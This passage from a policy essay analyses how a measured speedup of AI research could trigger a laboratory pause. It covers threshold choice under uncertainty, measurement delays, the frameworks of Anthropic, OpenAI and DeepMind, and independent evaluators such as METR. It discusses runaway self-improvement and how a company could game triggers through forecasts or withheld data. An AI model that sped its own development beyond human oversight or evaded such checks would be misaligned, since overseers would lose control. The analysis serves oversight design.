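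The data would have to include each team's experiment compute, because extra compute often leads a team both to use more AI and to make faster progress. The company would also have to keep one rater for the whole period and report the share separately for each kind of work. A share of 26% could mean that AI leads about a quarter of each kind of work, or nearly all of the coding and almost none of the decisions about what to try. The next model would probably affect companies in these two situations very differently.

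## Using a multiplier to trigger a pause

A measure of speed can trigger a pause only if someone attaches a rule to it. Such a rule might read: "If an outside evaluator finds it more likely than not that AI has at least doubled the speed at which a laboratory's algorithms improve, the laboratory will start no large training run until the evaluator accepts its case that the next model is safe." This example settles six things:

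- the quantity, which is the progress multiplier
- the baseline, which is the same laboratory without AI
- the threshold value, which is 2
- the standard of proof, which is "more likely than not"
- who measures, which is the outside evaluator
- what follows, which is a halt to large training runs

Anthropic's policy defines the first three at length, but doesn't specify how sure the company must be that progress has doubled. Anthropic does the measuring itself, and a finding that progress has doubled triggers much less than a pause.

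### An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2

METR's main estimate of Anthropic's observed acceleration was 1.9, but other assumptions about the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule required a pause at 2, whether Anthropic had to pause would depend on which of these numbers the rule used. The third column of the table shows how high the main estimate would have to be to trigger each rule, if the range stayed proportionally as wide.

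| The laboratory pauses when | On METR's figures | Central estimate that triggers a pause | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest estimate reaches 2 | Pause | 1.3 | Pausing over a small speedup |
| The central estimate reaches 2 | No pause | 2 | Either error, since small changes in method decide the result |
| The lowest estimate reaches 2 | No pause | 3.5 | Pausing long after progress has doubled |

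The choice among these rules depends on how bad each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that progress has really doubled, *F* the cost of pausing needlessly, and *M* the cost of carrying on when a pause was needed. Pausing is the better bet when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{M}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

METR's range came from comparing different analyses, so it doesn't give a probability. But if we treat it as a 95% interval around 1.9, the chance that the pace of progress had doubled is about 40%. A pause then makes sense if missing a needed pause would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as pausing needlessly. The rule based on the lowest estimate triggers a pause only when the chance reaches 97.5%, which is sensible only if a needless pause is 39 times as harmful as a missed one. The rule based on the highest estimate triggers a pause at 2.5%, which implies that a missed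 pause is 39 times as harmful as a needless one.

People who think a runaway could kill everyone may accept that opposite ratio. But a needless pause could hand the lead to a less careful rival, and after one false alarm few people would support a second pause. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the rule requires. A needless audit does little harm, so the highest estimate could reasonably trigger one, while a halt to training should need stronger evidence.

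The choice of rule also affects how willing a company is to share data. If only the lowest estimate counts, a company can delay the trigger by withholding evidence, which widens the range. If the highest estimate counts, a company whose rate of progress hasn't doubled can avoid a pause by providing data that narrows the range. With an estimate of 1.7, for example, it could carry on if the range were 1.5 to 1.9 but would have to stop if the range were 1 to 2.6.

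These differences would have mattered in the summer of 2026. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold by July 15, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. A rule that triggers a pause when a crossing is plausible would have done so in July, but one that requires a likely crossing would not have.

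A rule based on the progress multiplier would be even harder to apply, because it also requires estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused. As calculated earlier, METR's figures are compatible with multipliers from about 1.2 to 2.8.

### What waiting costs

More evidence would narrow the range, but progress continues while people collect it. At double speed, six months of gathering evidence would allow as much progress as a year at the old pace. If a safety team had expected a year to prepare for the next level of capability, AI would reach that level just as the evidence came in. If the speed rose steadily from two to three times the old pace during those six months, there would be 15 months' worth of progress.

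Six months is not an unusually long time to wait. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration and 29 afterwards, so three months at the new rate adds only 3.5 points more than three months at the old one. The uncertainty range around a single model's score on the public index can be wider than that, at nearly 4 points. After six months the difference is 7 points, which is easier to see, although one unusually large model could produce a jump of that size without any lasting change in speed.

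The actual delay at Anthropic was longer. The company's scores began rising faster around October 2025, and METR published its estimate on November 5, 2026. If that estimate is right, Anthropic had by then made progress that would have taken about two years at its old pace. METR published its finding about the models of July 15 on the same day, sixteen weeks after July 15. At double speed, a company makes more than seven months of progress in sixteen weeks.

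Anthropic's reporting schedule allows for delays like these. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. An acceleration that starts just after one report's cutoff might therefore not appear in a report for seven months. Outside reviewers then have 30 days to comment, bringing the total to about eight months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if a single internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but a gradual acceleration across several models might not meet that condition.

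Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure, if it happens at all. Waiting may not produce a clear answer, because Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Acting earlier

One remedy is to set the trigger below the speed that people actually want to avoid. Suppose a laboratory's speed relative to its old pace doubles every *T* months, and it takes *d* months to measure the speed and act on the result. To stop the laboratory at a target speed, the trigger has to be

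$$\text{trigger} = \text{target} \times 2^{-d/T}$$

If the speed doubles every twelve months and measurement takes six, stopping the laboratory at a speed of 2 requires a trigger of about 1.4. With a trigger of 2, the laboratory would not stop until the speed reached 2.8. If the speed doubles every six months, the formula gives a trigger of 1, so the rule would have to trigger a pause before there was any speedup to detect. If measurement took two months instead of six, the trigger in the first case could be 1.8.

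Low triggers will catch many speedups that have nothing to do with self-acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and coding agents were still weak. A trigger based on observed acceleration alone would have paused the company because of a new training method. Adding a test of what caused the speedup would prevent this, but evidence about causes takes the longest to gather. A low trigger is therefore better suited to responses that disrupt little. At a multiplier of 1.4, a rule could require a company to give outside evaluators its data every month and finish the safeguards it would need at 2, so that it would have less left to do if the speedup continued.

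A company can also act on forecasts, as Anthropic did when it told investors in a November filing that it had met its threshold. According to Zinner, the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated one day before the filing, and in it Anthropic said the model had probably not met the threshold by itself. The two statements are consistent because the filing concerned where the company was heading.

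Forecasts avoid the delay, but they are easy to get wrong or bias. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could forecast a slowdown, and nobody could refute it for months. It would help if companies had to give their forecasts to an evaluator before training each model, because the evaluator could later report how accurate they were. METR has seen some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Anthropic redacted them, but METR might still be able to publish a statement such as "the last three forecasts were too low" without revealing technical secrets. A company with a record of low forecasts would then face a lower trigger.

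### What crossing a threshold obliges a company to do

Crossing Anthropic's threshold doesn't automatically start a pause. The firmest new obligation is outside review of some risk reports. If a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish a review. Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer also assesses whether the public version's redactions are reasonable.

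This is a useful obligation, but Anthropic had already largely adopted the practice. METR reviewed the August report with access to the private version and published its review five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

The policy also lists safety work that Anthropic plans to do at this level:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems
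- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including attempts to fool the tests themselves
- internal searches for ways around its safeguards that work better than the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programs

Anthropic sets out its detailed goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that would stop even top-tier states from stealing a model, but doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't.

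Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting if it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

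Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. That could well be true, but it means the commitment to delay doesn't apply when a runaway would be most dangerous. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. In its November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

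杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report from the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a statement Anthropic made to investors on November 2. The company said it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It also said it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Such a rule would limit what people may hand over to AI, so it would resemble a labor-share trigger more than a speed trigger.

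OpenAI has promised a stronger response, but at a much higher speed. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set a "Critical" level for self-improvement. A model would reach it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if the faster pace had to last four months, 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate would occur before the halt. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, AI alone would have to raise the progress multiplier to 9 to reach that speed. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

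The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, but it gave no number for "substantially". Its main responses were tighter security for the model and a review of the safety case, including before large-scale use inside the company. This approach is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's, because a company could meet both requirements without slowing its research.

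### Who measures

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to represent the public interest. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks its competitors create anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

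Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The people who judge whether AI research is speeding up dangerously are therefore selling shares in a company whose business plan depends on that speedup. Second, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

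However, Anthropic's record doesn't show a consistent bias toward low figures. In August it published a speedup below 2 while privately considering a higher one plausible, but in November it declared the threshold met, based on forecasts that nobody outside the company could have used against it. That declaration had little effect on the company because no pause followed. An automatic pause would give it a much stronger reason to find a speedup just below the threshold, such as 1.9, so the case for having someone else measure the speedup grows with how much the trigger requires of the company.

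Outside evaluators have gained more independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything. They state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

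METR's acceleration assessment shows what such access can include. According to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores, compute figures, interviews, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of AI's speedup, and forecasts for a future model. This is most of what an evaluator needs to estimate a multiplier, but it doesn't include randomized comparisons of work with and without AI, which the company would have to run before sharing the results.

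Redactions hinder public debate more than they hinder a trigger. A trigger requires only a verdict, such as "more likely than not above 2", and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. The public would have to trust the evaluator, but a second evaluator could check the verdict by working from the same files without seeing the first one's answer. If the two disagreed about whether the company was above the threshold, that would be evidence that the threshold was too precise for the data.

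An outside evaluator can also lose access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, and a company close to triggering a pause would have good reason to withdraw from such an arrangement. A rule that relies on an outside evaluator therefore needs to specify what happens when a company stops cooperating. Treating refusal as crossing the threshold would remove the incentive to refuse.

### Speed in law

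Governments could make access compulsory, but the best-known AI laws don't use a speed threshold. They identify the most powerful models mainly by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53 and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Compute is easier to regulate because a company can count it and can estimate it before a training run begins. But if a laboratory's algorithms started improving three times as fast on the same computers, the laboratory would not cross any new compute threshold.

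SB 53 doesn't necessarily make a company's own speed threshold binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic says it meets such legal requirements through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy wouldn't necessarily break the law. Securities law has had a more visible effect so far. Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met its speed threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law can punish a company for misleading investors about the speed of its research, but it doesn't limit that speed.

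A legal trigger would need definitions that nobody has agreed on. In response to METR's findings, Lorica asks regulators what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what meaningful independent evaluation would require. Anthropic would leave the definitions to a regulator. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers, decide which of them have to argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. Until governments set that up, independent standards bodies could do some of the work voluntarily.

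A false alarm would also do less harm if the rule applied to every developer, since no company would lose its place to a rival that kept going. *F* in the earlier formula would fall, so weaker evidence would justify a pause. It could therefore be sensible both for an individual company to wait for strong evidence and for a government to act on weak evidence.

### Counting a pause in days

Speed measures can also show how much a pause achieves. Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and in October Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most such steps unless competitors took them too. On November 30, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced some steps that Anthropic would take alone. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026),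 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and said that as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

When the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay in December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the 42 days. This is probably because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better algorithms. If all AI progress everywhere stopped for 42 days, dangerous capabilities would arrive 42 days later.

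The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes overall progress *g* times as fast as the previous model did, waiting 14 days to use it postpones later capabilities by about

$$14\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right) \text{ days}$$

A 14-day wait delays progress by a little over one day if the new model makes progress 10% faster, and by seven days if it doubles the speed. The same rule therefore causes a longer delay as models become more useful to researchers. A company could choose the length of the wait by first estimating *g*, perhaps with the staggered trials described earlier. It could also run such a trial during the 14 days if a few randomly chosen teams could use the model from the start.

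These figures measure only postponement. A six-week delay could be worth more than 2 to 3 days if Anthropic uses it to fix a security weakness before training a model worth stealing. Pausing general release causes almost no postponement, because Anthropic's researchers can still use the new models, but it keeps those models away from people who would misuse them.
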